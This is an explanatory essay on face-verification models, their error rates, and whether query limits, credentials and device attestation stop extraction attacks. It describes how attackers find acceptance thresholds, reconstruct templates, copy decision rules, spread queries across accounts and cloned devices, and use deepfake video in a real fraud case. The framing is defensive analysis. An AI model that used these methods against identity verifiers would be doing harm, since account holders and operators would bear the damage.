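# Access control and rate limiting around AI models that judge identity, and what repeated queries can still reveal

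## How a model judges identity and what can be asked of it

Automated identity verification uses a computer model to decide whether a face, voice, document or login belongs to the person claiming it. People use it to unlock phones, banks use it to open accounts remotely, and airports use it to match travellers to their papers. The system that makes the decision, called the *verifier*, compares a submitted sample with a stored or supplied reference and accepts or rejects the claimed identity. A *query* is one input submitted to the model, together with the model's answer.

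Operators control who may query the model and from which devices, and they cap how many queries a person may send per hour or in total. They do this partly to stop impostors from trying until they get in, and partly because someone who collects enough answers may learn how the model decides. How much anyone can learn depends first on what a query may contain and what the model returns, and both vary widely between a phone, a bank's login page and a commercial face-matching service.

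### One face check, step by step

When a customer opens a bank account from home, she may photograph her identity card and then her own face, and software decides whether the two pictures show the same person. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a lecture from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the steps. The software finds the face in each picture and aligns it to a standard position. A neural network then turns each aligned face into a *template*, a list of numbers (often 512) that is similar for pictures of the same person and dissimilar for pictures of different people. The software compares the two templates to produce a single number, the *similarity score*. It accepts the customer if the score reaches a set value, the *threshold*, and refuses her otherwise.

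Real systems add two components to this core. A quality check asks the customer to retake the picture if it is too dark or blurred, and an attack detector looks for signs that the camera is pointed at a printed photograph or a mask.

The comparison itself is simple arithmetic. As Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking High Confidence*, explain, recent systems scale every template to length one, so that each face becomes a direction in a space of several hundred dimensions. For two templates *x* and *y* the score is then the cosine of the angle between them:

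s = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + x₅₁₂y₅₁₂

A score of 1 means that the directions coincide, and a score of 0 means that they are perpendicular. To find a strict threshold for four openly available models, Kim and colleagues drew one photograph each of 4,096 people, compared every photograph with every other (about 8.4 million pairs) and looked for the score that only one pair in a million exceeded. Over 1,000 such draws, this threshold averaged between 0.52 and 0.55, depending on the model, which corresponds to an angle of 56 to 59 degrees. An angle that wide is still strict because two directions picked at random in 512 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so two strangers very rarely score 0.5. The inputs that score exactly at the threshold form the *decision boundary*.

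### Two kinds of error

Two photographs of the same person never produce exactly the same template, because lighting, pose, age and expression change it. Some pairs from the same person therefore score low, and some pairs from different people score high. The *false match rate* (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the verifier wrongly accepts. The *false non-match rate* (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between a person and their own reference that it wrongly rejects.

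A toy example shows why moving the threshold cannot bring both error rates to zero. Ten genuine comparisons score 0.38, 0.47, 0.55, 0.61, 0.66, 0.70, 0.72, 0.75, 0.78 and 0.83, and ten comparisons between strangers score −0.05, 0.00, 0.02, 0.06, 0.09, 0.13, 0.18, 0.24, 0.33 and 0.42.

| Threshold | Strangers accepted (FMR) | Genuine users refused (FNMR) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
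| 0.40 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.50 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

All three rows use the same model. Only a model that separates the two groups of scores more widely would improve both columns at once. Choosing a point on the trade-off is a policy decision, and Grother describes the threshold as something the system's owner sets.

Most owners favour a low FMR. Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025) explain in *Digital Identity Guidelines*, NIST's rules for logging in to US government services, that a genuine user who fails can usually try again or use another method. They require an FMR of 1 in 10,000 or better and recommend an FNMR below 5%. The previous edition's FMR threshold was 1 in 1,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*, which attributes the change partly to better technology. If a service just met the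 new figures and received a million genuine login attempts a day and 10,000 from strangers showing their own faces, it would wrongly refuse 50,000 genuine attempts and wrongly accept about one stranger.

A raw score can't be interpreted without a corresponding error rate. Grother ran two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, through several face recognition algorithms. One from 2025 gave a score of 0.4118, and one from 2024 gave 6803.72. Both were strong matches, because fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would score that high on either algorithm. An algorithm from 2014 gave 0.562, which is higher than 0.4118 but was a failed match, because about one in 500 pairs of strangers would score at least that high on it.

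A threshold's error rate is also an average over people. For one algorithm with a nominal FMR of about 1 in 33,000, Grother shows rates among men aged 20 to 35 ranging from 1 in 24,000 for pairs born in one region to 1 in 1,550 for pairs born in another. Temoshok and colleagues want their rate of 1 in 10,000 to hold for every demographic group at a single fixed threshold, so in practice the group with the highest rate determines how strict the threshold must be.

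### Verification, identification and fraud scoring

The bank's check is *verification*, a one-to-one comparison to determine whether she is the person she claims to be. *Identification* searches a collection for an unnamed face. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells both, makes the same distinction in *Rekognition face matching*, with one operation for comparing a source face with a target face and another for searching a collection.

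A search is more likely to produce a false match than a single comparison is. If a stranger matches any one entry with probability *p*, and the comparisons are independent, a search of *N* entries produces at least one false match with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, and about *Np* false matches on average. With an FMR of one in a million, which is excellent for verification, a search of 12 million people would return about twelve false matches. Large galleries also contain twins and siblings, whose scores the independence assumption does not cover. Operators therefore either raise the threshold considerably or have a person review the output. Grother distinguishes these two policies. In a "lights out" search, the system returns only candidates above the threshold, and the operator treats the result as final. In an investigation, the system returns a fixed number of candidates, say eight, whatever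 their scores, and a person reviews them. An investigative search therefore returns eight wrong candidates when the person sought is not in the collection.

Fraud scoring is a broader judgment of whether the whole attempt looks legitimate, and the face may be only one input. Temoshok and colleagues mention a user's IP address, location, browser details and the timing of requests as ways to spot unusual behaviour, and they let verifiers consider signed statements from a device about its make and condition. Other possible signals include typing speed, the angle at which someone holds a phone, and the anti-counterfeiting features of a scanned identity card. A fraud model combines such signals into one risk score, and the operator decides how to act on it. The same face, with the same similarity score, might pass on a customer's usual phone but trigger an extra check on a new device in another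 country.

In fraud scoring, the secrets to find out are the *decision factors*, meaning the features of the input and the weights the model gives them, whereas in a plain face comparison they are in the network and one threshold. Fraud scoring may also have no single reference, since the model can compare an attempt with the account's own history or with past fraud on other accounts.

### Three places to put a query

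Who can query a verifier, and what they get for it, depends mainly on where the comparison takes place.

| | On the user's device | At a central verifier | Through a commercial comparison service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who submits inputs | Whoever holds the device | Anyone who can reach the login or sign-up page | Any customer with an account and permission |
| Who supplies the reference | The owner, at enrolment | The operator's records, or the claimant's identity document | The caller |
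| Who sets the threshold | The manufacturer | The operator | The caller |
| What comes back | Yes or no | Whatever the operator chooses, often yes or no and a prompt to retry | A similarity score, details of each face, specific error messages |

Apple's Face ID is the best-known system that compares faces on the device. According to Apple's *Biometric security*, the phone's camera projects thousands of infrared dots onto the face and sends digitally signed images and depth maps to the Secure Enclave, a protected part of the hardware. The Secure Enclave computes a template from them and compares it with the enrolled one. According to Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology*, an app that requests a Face ID check receives only a success or failure result, and the phone requires the passcode after five failures. Apple puts the chance that a random person could unlock a given phone at less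 than one in a million, though it is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13.

The reference stored on the phone can also change. Apple's *Facial matching security* explains that after a successful match, the phone may add a new template to the stored ones for a limited number of further matches. If a face narrowly fails and the user immediately enters the passcode, the phone takes another capture and adds that. The phone therefore has a second, lower threshold for near misses, but meeting it does not unlock the phone by itself. Anyone probing such a phone needs to have it in hand and gets one bit of information per attempt about one person's reference, which can change as the owner uses the phone.

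A central verifier is easier to reach and more rewarding to attack than one on a device, because it receives samples over a network and holds references for many people. For this reason, Temoshok and colleagues recommend comparing samples on the device, and they require the sensor or device to authenticate itself before any central comparison. The operator decides how much to reveal in reply. A bare refusal reveals the least but doesn't tell honest customers what went wrong, while a prompt such as "move into better light" also reveals how the system judged the sample's quality. In remote sign-up, the claimant supplies the reference as well as the sample. A forged card with the forger's own portrait would produce a perfect face match, so detecting the fraud depends on the document check.

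Commercial services return the most detail of the three, because their customers are developers who need it. With AWS's *CompareFaces*, the caller submits two images, and the service compares the largest face in the first with up to 100 faces in the second. For each match, it returns a similarity score between 0 and 100, along with the face's position, landmarks and pose, and the image's brightness and sharpness. The caller can set the similarity threshold anywhere from 0 to 100 in the request, with a default of 80, so the threshold filters the output but provides no protection. The service returns different errors for a missing face, an oversized or unreadable image, a lack of permission and too many requests. AWS's *SearchFaces* searches a stored collection and returns an identifier and a similarity score for each matching face.

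The 0-to-100 score differs from the cosine, and Kim and colleagues note that providers do not publish the formula for it. They also report that AWS recommends a threshold of 99 or higher for law enforcement, so the default does not suit every use. Some attacks in the research literature assume even more access, with the system returning the template itself. A template is several hundred numbers, while a score is one number and a yes or no is a single bit.

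A system can also combine these places. For example, a bank may run its own login page but buy the face comparison from a commercial service. Customers then see yes or no, while the bank's developers see scores. Kim and colleagues note that hiding the score on the public page gives no protection against such insiders.

### Why a face is not a password

A password works because only its owner knows it. Temoshok and colleagues write that biometric traits "do not constitute secrets", because anyone can photograph a face, people leave fingerprints on what they touch, and a high-resolution camera can capture an iris. This is one of five reasons they give for allowing only limited use of biometrics.

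Another reason is that the required false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000 applies to "zero-effort" impostors, strangers who present their own faces, and not to someone who presents a picture of the account holder. Tightening the threshold does not fix this, because a good copy of the right face scores high for the same reason that the face itself does. Biometric comparison is also probabilistic, whereas a password or cryptographic key is either right or wrong. Biometrics are harder to replace as well. An operator can cancel a stolen password in a minute, but methods for making biometric templates revocable are not widely available. The last reason is privacy, especially where an operator stores many people's templates in one place.

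These reasons apply more strongly to some traits than to others. Grother rates faces as easy to obtain, both online and in person, but fingerprints and irises as difficult, because few databases hold them and irises are hard to photograph well, with brown eyes requiring near-infrared light. The secrecy objection is strongest for faces, which are also what remote services most often ask for. The guidelines are strictest on voice and forbid voice comparison outright.

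Temoshok and colleagues conclude that a biometric may be used only with a physical authenticator, such as a phone holding a cryptographic key, and that users must always have a non-biometric alternative. Under that rule, an attacker with a perfect copy of someone's face still needs that person's authenticator. The rule binds US federal agencies but is optional for other organisations. If a private service requires only a face for access to an account, only the verifier's judgement protects that account.

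## What an attacker can extract, and the argument for limiting queries

*Extraction* means learning from a model's answers something its operator meant to keep secret. Security writers use the word for several different goals, four of which matter for identity checks. An attacker may want one input that the verifier accepts as somebody else, the template or face of an enrolled person, the position of the threshold or decision boundary, or a working copy of the whole decision rule. A query limit that stops one of these attacks can be useless against another.

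### Four goals

| Goal | Who bears the harm | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| One accepted input | The account holder and the operator | One account |
| An enrolled person's template or face | That person | One person, at every service that knows the face |
| The threshold or decision boundary | Nobody directly; it makes other attacks cheaper | The threshold often covers all users, a boundary only one reference |
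| A copy of the decision rule | The operator and everyone the model protects | The whole model |

Someone who wants a single accepted input does not need to know why it works. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, calls this evasion and classifies it as an attack on integrity, separate from the privacy attacks that recover data or details of the model. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) studies filters that divide all possible inputs into two groups, one of which forms a convex region (one without dents or holes). The attacker wants to get a refused input accepted while changing it as little as possible. A spammer wants to keep most of a message's wording, and an impostor might want a picture that passes as the account holder but still looks like himself. If the attacker measures change by adding up the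 changes to each feature, the number of queries needed to get close to the smallest possible change grows only polynomially with the number of features, whereas mapping the filter's whole boundary can take exponentially many.

The theorem proves that an attacker can get in with relatively few queries while most of the boundary stays unknown to him. It does not establish how many queries an attack on a face verifier would take, because it assumes that the attacker can submit any point in the feature space and starts with one accepted example. A person at a login page has to submit pictures and may not yet have one that passes.

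Reconstructing a template or a face does more lasting damage, since the victim cannot replace a face as she would a password. According to Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel (2026), in *A Deeper Dive into the Irreversibility of PolyProtect*, whoever holds the data can impersonate the person, follow them across applications that enrolled the same face, and estimate attributes such as sex, race, age and hair colour. The damage spreads further if the reconstruction also works on other systems. *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (2026), which rebuilds templates and faces from scores and even from yes-or-no results, considers four situations, in which the new system holds either the same photograph of the victim or a different one, and uses either the same network or a different one. The attack is hardest when both the photograph and the network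 differ, as they do in most other services.

Standard taxonomies don't fit this goal well. *Input threats*, guidance from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security advice, defines model inversion as reconstructing part of the training set. A customer who enrolled yesterday was probably never in the training set, yet an attacker would want her template. NIST's description of data reconstruction fits better because it also covers "other sensitive input data".

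The threshold is a single number, while the decision boundary is a surface in the space of possible pictures, and each enrolled reference has its own boundary. An attacker who has one accepted and one refused input, and can make inputs in between, can test the midpoint and halve the interval with each answer. Narrowing an interval from width G to width η takes log₂(G/η) answers, or about ten for a thousandfold narrowing. This finds one point on one person's boundary. To get the threshold from that point, the attacker also needs a way to compute the score. Once he knows the threshold, he knows how good a forgery has to be and can discard poor ones without submitting them.

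*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes several degrees of copying a model's decision rule. An exact copy, with every internal weight the same, is impossible for common kinds of network because different weights can produce identical answers. For example, multiplying the weights going into a neuron by a positive number and dividing the weights coming out by the same number leaves every answer unchanged, so an attacker can't tell the two versions apart by querying them. The strictest achievable goal is a *functionally equivalent* copy, which agrees with the original on every possible input. A copy with high *fidelity* agrees with the original on most inputs of some relevant kind, including those the original gets wrong. A copy with high *task accuracy* gives mostly correct answers, whether or not they match the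 original's.

Suppose a verifier gets 98 of 100 comparisons right. A copy that gets all 100 right has perfect accuracy but only 98% fidelity, which measures agreement with the original. A competitor who wants a product to sell would prefer that copy, but an impostor would prefer one that reproduces the two mistakes, because one of them may let the impostor in.

The usual way to copy a model is to collect many inputs with the model's answers and train a *surrogate model* to give the same answers. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes this procedure for models that return probabilities and for models that return only a label. *Model Extraction*, from the US research organisation RAND, notes that a surrogate can serve as a safe "training range" on which to look for weaknesses before touching the original. Copying a model can therefore help an attacker find an input that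 the original accepts. A copy of a fraud-scoring model would also contain the factors behind its decisions, and someone who knows which signals count can prepare an attempt on any account.

### Hard cases for the definition

An answer seems to count as extraction when it is useful for something beyond the attempt it decided. Suppose a stranger tries his own face on somebody else's account and gets in, as will happen now and then at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. This is an ordinary false match, since he used nothing learned from an earlier answer. The case changes if he comes back, because he now knows that his face opens this account. The operator would certainly have kept that from him, and he can use it to get in again or as the starting point of a search.

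After several failed attempts to unlock her phone, a user takes off her glasses and it unlocks. She has learned something that will help her next time, but this is not extraction, because the operator never meant to hide it and many services print the same advice on the screen. A customer who notices that his bank skips its extra check whenever he logs in from his old laptop has learned a decision factor that the bank would probably prefer to keep secret. He means no harm, but this still counts as extraction, because the definition depends on what someone learned, not why. The definition therefore fits the operator's position, since a defender typically does not know whether a query is benign or hostile, according to *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*.

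Paying customers are harder to classify. AWS's face comparison lets the caller set the threshold, so there is no threshold to discover. Suppose instead that a bank buys a yes-or-no service whose vendor fixed the threshold, and runs thousands of test pairs through it to find out how strict it is. The bank is responsible for the error rates of its own login page, and a vendor's assurance may not be enough. But the same pairs and answers could also train a surrogate. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) notes that many AI providers forbid customers to train models on their outputs. The contract therefore distinguishes the two uses, since the queries themselves may look identical. If the contract allows the bank to measure error rates, doing so is not extraction, because the vendor isn't keeping those rates secret from the bank. If the contract doesn't address the matter, it is unclear under the definition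 whether the testing counts as extraction, and the vendor should say what it regards as confidential.

### The argument for limits

The case for limiting queries has four premises.

1. Useful extraction needs more than N answers.
2. The operator can count the answers that reach one attacker or concern one target.
3. A limit of N or fewer still serves honest users.
4. The attacker has no cheaper source of the same knowledge.

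So the limit prevents extraction. For short, these are the premises of cost, counting, honest use and no substitute.

The argument is valid. Suppose an attacker succeeded despite the limit. His knowledge came either from the model's answers or from another source. The no-substitute premise rules out another source. If his knowledge came from the answers, then by the cost premise he had more than N of them, but the operator stopped at N. Both cases lead to a contradiction.

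That proof doesn't depend on the honest-use premise, which is included to ensure that an operator could actually adopt the limit. Without it, a limit of zero would be enough, since switching the service off does prevent extraction. The word "cheaper" in the no-substitute premise also needs a strict reading. Once a limit has closed the query route, almost any other route is cheaper by comparison, so the premise must be that no other source exists at a price the attacker would pay.

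N also depends on the attacker's goal, so there are four separate arguments. Evidence that supports the cost premise in one may provide no support for it in another.

A limit of N answers can block an attack only if the attack needs more than N. OWASP roughly estimates that evasion and model inversion take thousands of queries when the attacker knows nothing about the model, and about a tenth as many with full knowledge. It puts adversarial patches, which are small local changes such as a sticker, at tens of queries. Copying a model takes a number of queries proportional to the variety of its inputs.

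Some models have also been proved hard to copy, but the proofs support less than they seem to. Jagielski and colleagues constructed two-layer networks of width 3k that take on the order of pᵏ queries to copy exactly, where p is the number of values each input feature can have. With 256 brightness levels and k = 10, that is about 10²⁴ queries for a network only 30 neurons wide. Such a network can return zero on all but a minute fraction of inputs, which the attacker has to find. A copy that always returned zero would almost never disagree with it on random inputs. The proof therefore applies to functionally equivalent copies in the worst case, and doesn't rule out an attacker getting a high-fidelity copy for ordinary faces with far fewer queries. NIST cites the same paper as showing that functionally equivalent extraction is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every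 case, but the paper's theorem only concerns checking whether two networks with known weights are equivalent. That theorem is about computing time, while the argument for limiting queries depends on how many answers an attacker needs.

The argument for limiting queries assumes that the operator adds up all the answers an attacker receives. OWASP warns that people with several accounts can get more queries than the configured limit suggests. What the operator should count also depends on the attacker's goal. Anyone trying to reconstruct one bank customer's template has to ask about that customer, so a count per target includes all their queries, however many accounts or devices they use. But the operator would not detect a stranger this way if he tried his face once on each of 10,000 accounts. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, he has a 63% chance of at least one acceptance if the comparisons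 are independent, and no account records more than one attempt. An attacker copying a decision rule may have no particular target, and a commercial comparison service where the caller supplies both pictures has no enrolled target. In these cases the operator can only count queries per attacker, and attackers can evade that count by using extra accounts.

**Honest use.** The counterexample is a legitimate user who needs more than N answers. A customer who logs in three times a day would use up a lifetime allowance of 2,000 in under two years, and 2,000 is no more than the "thousands" that OWASP expects an uninformed attacker to need. The bank testing its vendor needs about 30,000 independent comparisons between strangers, with no false matches, to be 95% confident that the false match rate is below 1 in 10,000. OWASP lists real-time identity and fraud detection systems with strict latency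 constraints as possible exceptions to rate limits.

The argument for limiting queries assumes that an attacker can't get the same knowledge without querying the model, and it fails if they can. *LBFTI* (2026), a study of turning templates back into faces, assumes an attacker who obtained the template from a database leak, an internal breach or an intercepted transmission. *DiffMI* (2025) adds that services often store templates unencrypted because people regard them as harmless. Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues try to make such a leak less useful by storing a transformed template, computed with numbers specific to each person. For attackers who want to copy the model itself, *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes how they turn to other data when query access is restricted, and then to side channels such as physical traces of the computation.

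The argument for limiting queries assumes that an attacker has to query the model to get what they want. For faces, this assumption is weakest when the attacker wants an accepted input or a likeness, because a photograph from the victim's social media page may supply either without any queries. The assumption is much stronger for a fraud model's decision factors, which no one posts online. Unless someone inside the company leaks them, the model's answers may be the only way to learn them.

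### What the official guidance assumes

RAND, OWASP, MITRE and NIST all mention query limits as a defence against extraction. None of them says that limits prevent it.

OWASP says that rate limiting slows attacks down "rather than preventing them outright". It advises operators to estimate how many answers an attack needs and calculate how long the limit would delay it. For example, 10,000 queries at one per minute take about 167 hours, or a week. This advice assumes the premises of cost and counting, but in a weaker form than the argument needs, because a limit per minute delays the attacker without capping the total number of queries. At five queries a day, the same attack would take five and a half years. The operator may well have replaced the model by then, but the victim will still have the same face. OWASP also concedes that transfer attacks, which the attacker prepares on a similar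 model, need no queries to the target, and it considers copying "typically hard to protect against" where a service allows intensive use.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them that the US non-profit updated in July 2026, recommends short-term rate limits together with longer-term quotas for each user, key, customer organisation or device. The quotas are closer to what the argument requires, because they can cap the total number of queries. MITRE says that limits can increase the time and cost of extraction, which again assumes that extraction takes many queries and that the operator can count each attacker's queries. It lists exceptions: attackers can distribute requests, rotate accounts or use stolen credentials to avoid being counted, and some attacks need few requests or target an offline model. It gives no similar warning about honest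 users. A separate entry advises operators to withhold scores and templates or reduce their precision. This directly supports the assumption that extraction takes many queries, because an attacker should need more answers if each reveals less.

RAND comes closest to claiming that query limits make model extraction meaningfully harder and that operators can enforce them. It implies this on its page on model extraction, where it calls these attacks relatively easy "without safeguards, such as access controls or query limits". RAND is more cautious in its tables of security controls, where it credits access control and individual access tokens with reducing model theft, but lists a cap on requests per source only as a defence against overload and the abuse of business processes.

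NIST is the most sceptical of query limits. It lists them among the mitigations for model extraction but immediately adds that motivated, well-resourced attackers can get around them. It does not say which premise of the argument for limits such attackers would break. If they open more accounts, the operator can make accounts harder to get, but no limit on queries will help if they buy a leaked copy of the model.

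## Authorisation and origin: establishing who is asking

Counting queries requires an operator to recognise which ones come from the same attacker, or at least which ones concern the same target. Operators can demand something from callers before answering, such as a key or a particular camera, and they can check where a query seems to come from.

RAND's *Access Controls* divides the checking of callers into identification (who the caller claims to be), authentication (testing that claim) and authorisation (deciding what the caller may do). A login page fits this scheme awkwardly because the verifier behind it performs the authentication, so it has to answer callers before anyone has established who they are.

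### Keys, operations and sensors

The outermost control is a credential. A company that buys face comparisons gets a key, a secret string that its software sends with every request, and the service refuses requests without one. This keeps out casual strangers and lets the service log each query under a customer's name. But the person using the key may be an employee of that customer, a contractor or a thief.

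The operator can then restrict what each key can do. RAND repeats OWASP's advice to grant each caller the least access its job requires, deny everything else by default and check permission on every request. The server behind a bank's login page only needs to submit a sample and a named account, and learn whether the sample matches that account's template. If its key allows nothing more, someone who breaks into that server can't search the whole customer base with a stranger's photograph, download templates or read scores.

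Restricting whose identity a caller can query helps even more. NIST accepts a face only together with a physical authenticator, so a bank can check the key in the customer's phone first and run the face comparison only if the key is valid. A stranger without her phone then can't submit a single query about her, so he can neither search for an input that passes as her nor reconstruct her template from the answers. He can still open an account in his own name, enrol his own face and query the verifier through his own phone. Whatever he learns about a shared threshold or fraud model applies to every other customer. Remote sign-up doesn't have this protection, because a new customer has no registered phone yet.

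A further layer controls which camera or device may supply the sample. It is aimed at *injection attacks*, in which the attacker feeds data into the system behind the camera in place of a real capture. For comparisons at a central verifier, Temoshok and colleagues require two things beyond general protection of the data:

- The verifier must authenticate the sensor, or the device containing it, before the sensor captures anything.
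- The sample must travel over an authenticated protected channel, an encrypted connection whose ends have proved who they are. If the channel ends at the device and not at the sensor, the device has to resist having its sensor replaced.

The verifier may also restrict the samples it accepts for a stored template to those from certain makes or models of sensor. Guidelines by Temoshok and colleagues recommend, but don't require, that the verifier determine how well the sensor works and whether anyone has tampered with it. It can do so by recognising a known sensor, relying on test results, or requesting an *attestation* from the device, which is a signed statement about the device itself. An attestation can cover the device's manufacturer and condition, its security features, the type and accuracy of its biometric sensor, and the properties of its cryptographic key. The guidelines recommend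 that verifiers use attestation in systems for federal staff and contractors. For other systems, they let verifiers treat it as one factor in a risk decision.

Many query attacks, like the theorem of Nelson and colleagues, assume that the attacker can submit any input he likes. Sensor authentication removes that freedom by requiring a genuine camera, so he must put a physical object in front of it. He can't change individual pixels or submit the exact midpoint between two pictures, and the lighting and focus differ slightly each time. This makes it harder to locate a boundary precisely or to reconstruct a template from many small changes. Sensor authentication doesn't stop a good mask, which the attack detector has to catch. Commercial comparison services can't use it because they are designed for customers to upload image files.

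Comparing samples on the device, as NIST prefers, restricts attackers further because they need a different phone for each victim. However, the bank never sees the failed attempts and depends on the phone's manufacturer to count them.

None of these layers helps much when the authorised caller is the attacker. A bank's developer may have a valid key and permission to see scores, and a customer may rent out her account along with her phone. Temoshok and colleagues say that their protections are meant to address theft, and that "very few technical controls" can detect or prevent deliberate sharing. Against such callers, the operator can only reduce what each answer contains and how many answers they get.

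### Access for auditors and researchers

Auditors are authorised, but their queries look like model extraction. If checking NIST's false match rate takes about 30,000 comparisons for one demographic group, an auditor who examines eight groups needs about 240,000. A limit tight enough to stop someone copying the model would probably also stop the audit.

Researchers disagree about how much access an audit needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least black-box access, in which the auditor only submits inputs and sees outputs. This access provides evidence about the actual system, and auditors can easily repeat queries. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that auditors should have more. White-box access to a model's weights and internal calculations lets them mount stronger attacks and interpret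 the model more thoroughly, and its documentation and training data help them choose better tests. Many audits get less than even black-box access. *Access Denied* (2025) cites researchers who regard insufficient access as the main weakness of algorithm audits.

An auditor who has the model's weights already has its entire decision rule, so query limits do not restrict what she could leak. The operator has to rely on vetting and contracts instead. For audits of highly capable AI models, *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) suggests requiring security clearances for anyone who gets more than black-box access.

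A verifier's operator can often meet an auditor's needs with a separate key that has a high rate limit but works only on a test collection of volunteers' faces. The auditor can then measure error rates without querying any customer's template. The answers would still reveal the threshold, and the auditor could use them to train a surrogate model, so the contract has to address both risks.

Attackers may also apply for such privileges. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that people setting up fraudulent accounts most commonly exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up organisations. It has since tightened verification for all three. Generous access for researchers is worthwhile, but the operator has to verify their identities.

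### What the origin of a query proves

When a caller has no credential, or one that anybody can get, the operator has to fall back on circumstantial signals.

A **network address** shows which connection traffic came from. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) notes that websites long treated one address as one user, although an address identifies only a device or a network. A whole office may share one address, and one person can appear under many by using a virtual private network (VPN), which forwards traffic through other machines. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) points out that an address can stand for an identity only because a central body allocates addresses, and that changes to the allocation, such as a proposed privacy extension to internet addressing, can silently break systems that rely on it.

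**Location.** The operator can estimate a user's location from the network address or accept the position that the phone reports, but in either case the user may be somewhere else. The security company Group-IB examined phones that fraudsters had used against an Indonesian bank and found tools on them for faking the satellite position. An unexpected country is still a reasonable cause for an extra check, as long as the operator allows for customers who travel.

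**Puzzles.** A solved "select all the traffic lights" puzzle used to suggest that a person was present. By 2010, according to Porcelli, people were solving such puzzles for as little as one dollar per thousand, and programs now solve them too. A solved puzzle therefore proves only that the caller spent a very small amount of money or computing time.

Fraud-detection software often assigns an identifier to each device. Group-IB found that most such systems give a separate identifier to every cloned copy of an app, so one phone running twenty copies looks like twenty phones. Group-IB recognised the clones in the Indonesian case partly because many supposedly different devices had identical attributes.

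**Attestation** is the strongest of the signals because it rests on a key that is hard to copy. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) describes the usual procedure on phones. The platform creates a key pair tied to the app and the phone's hardware, and the private key never leaves the protected hardware. The app's server sends a challenge, the phone returns a signed statement about the app and the device, and the server checks the signature against certificates from the platform's maker.

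The two main services prove somewhat different things. According to *I-HITL* (2026), Google's Play Integrity returns a signed verdict that covers the operating system and whether the app matches the version distributed through Google's store. Apple's App Attest proves that a request came from a genuine copy of the app on a genuine Apple device, and its signed requests include a counter so that nobody can record one and send it again. App Attest proves nothing about the operating system, so a bank relying on it has to assume, without being able to check, that nobody has removed the phone's built-in restrictions.

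Both services also measure the app only when it loads, not while it runs. That matters for face verification because the video arrives after loading. A genuine app on a genuine phone is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that the pictures came from the phone's camera.

Genuine evidence can also come from the wrong machine. *PRA-TLS* (2026), which proposes an attestation protocol, describes a relay attack in which a malicious program obtains valid evidence from a legitimate machine and presents it as its own. A server that checks only the signature and the measurements will accept it, so the server also has to confirm that the evidence belongs to the program and machine in the current session.

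Even flawless attestation verifies only the device, and a fraudster can buy a genuine phone. It does, however, let the operator tie a query limit to something that costs money to replace. An attacker can change his network address for almost nothing, but he has to pay for each new phone, provided the operator recognises clones.

### What to attach a counter to

Each of these signals can carry a counter, and so can the target or the service as a whole. They fail in different places.

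| Counter attached to | What it restrains | What it misses | Honest people it can hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The caller's account or key | One customer requesting thousands of comparisons | One person with many accounts | Auditors, and banks testing a vendor |
| The target person | All attempts to pass as one customer or reconstruct her template | One attempt on each of many people; copying the rule through the attacker's own accounts | The customer, if a stranger's failures lock her out |
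| The device | One phone serving many accounts | Many phones, or clones that register as separate phones | Families sharing a tablet |
| The network address | A burst of queries from one connection | Queries spread over many addresses | Everyone in the same office |
| The whole service | A surge above normal traffic | A slow attack that ordinary traffic hides | All users at once |

An operator can run several counters together. Suppose it allows *a* answers per account, *d* per device and *t* per target. An attacker with *A* accounts and *D* devices, who is interested in *T* targets, then gets at most

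min(aA, dD, tT)

answers, because every query has to pass all three counters. With a single target, T = 1 and the bound is at most *t*, as long as the operator knows which template each query concerns.

If an attacker does not care which target he reaches, *T* may be the entire customer base, and an attacker copying the decision rule can add targets by opening accounts of his own. The bound then depends on accounts and devices, so the premise of counting holds only if accounts and devices are a reasonable proxy for people.

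### Three cases of spread-out queries

In August 2026 Spanish police announced the arrest of a man in Murcia they accuse of deceiving a company that issues electronic certificates for signing documents online. The company checked applicants by video. According to Europa Press' *Detenido al fallar la máscara facial de IA*, the man held up forged identity cards while software changed his face to match the photograph on each card. Police counted 38 attempts on more than 30 real people's identities, an average of fewer than 1.3 per identity. A limit on attempts per identity strict enough to stop this pattern would also stop honest applicants who need a second try.

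Counting attempts by network address, phone line or total traffic would have worked little better. He connected through VPNs, so his network address would not have identified him. Investigators traced more than 320 phone lines to 24 mobile devices, with most of the lines registered in stolen names. They haven't said how he used the lines, but he had more than eight for every attempt. His 38 video calls were far too few to stand out in a company's total traffic.

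The company noticed and reported a run of suspicious requests, but the man's identity came out because the software lagged for about a second during a live call and staff saw his real face. Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster's cover* (2026) adds that police have not disclosed how many of the attempts succeeded. Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification* argues that detecting injected video could have protected the process. Judging by the numbers, it also seems to me that control over the camera had a chance of working here, whereas counting requests had almost no chance.

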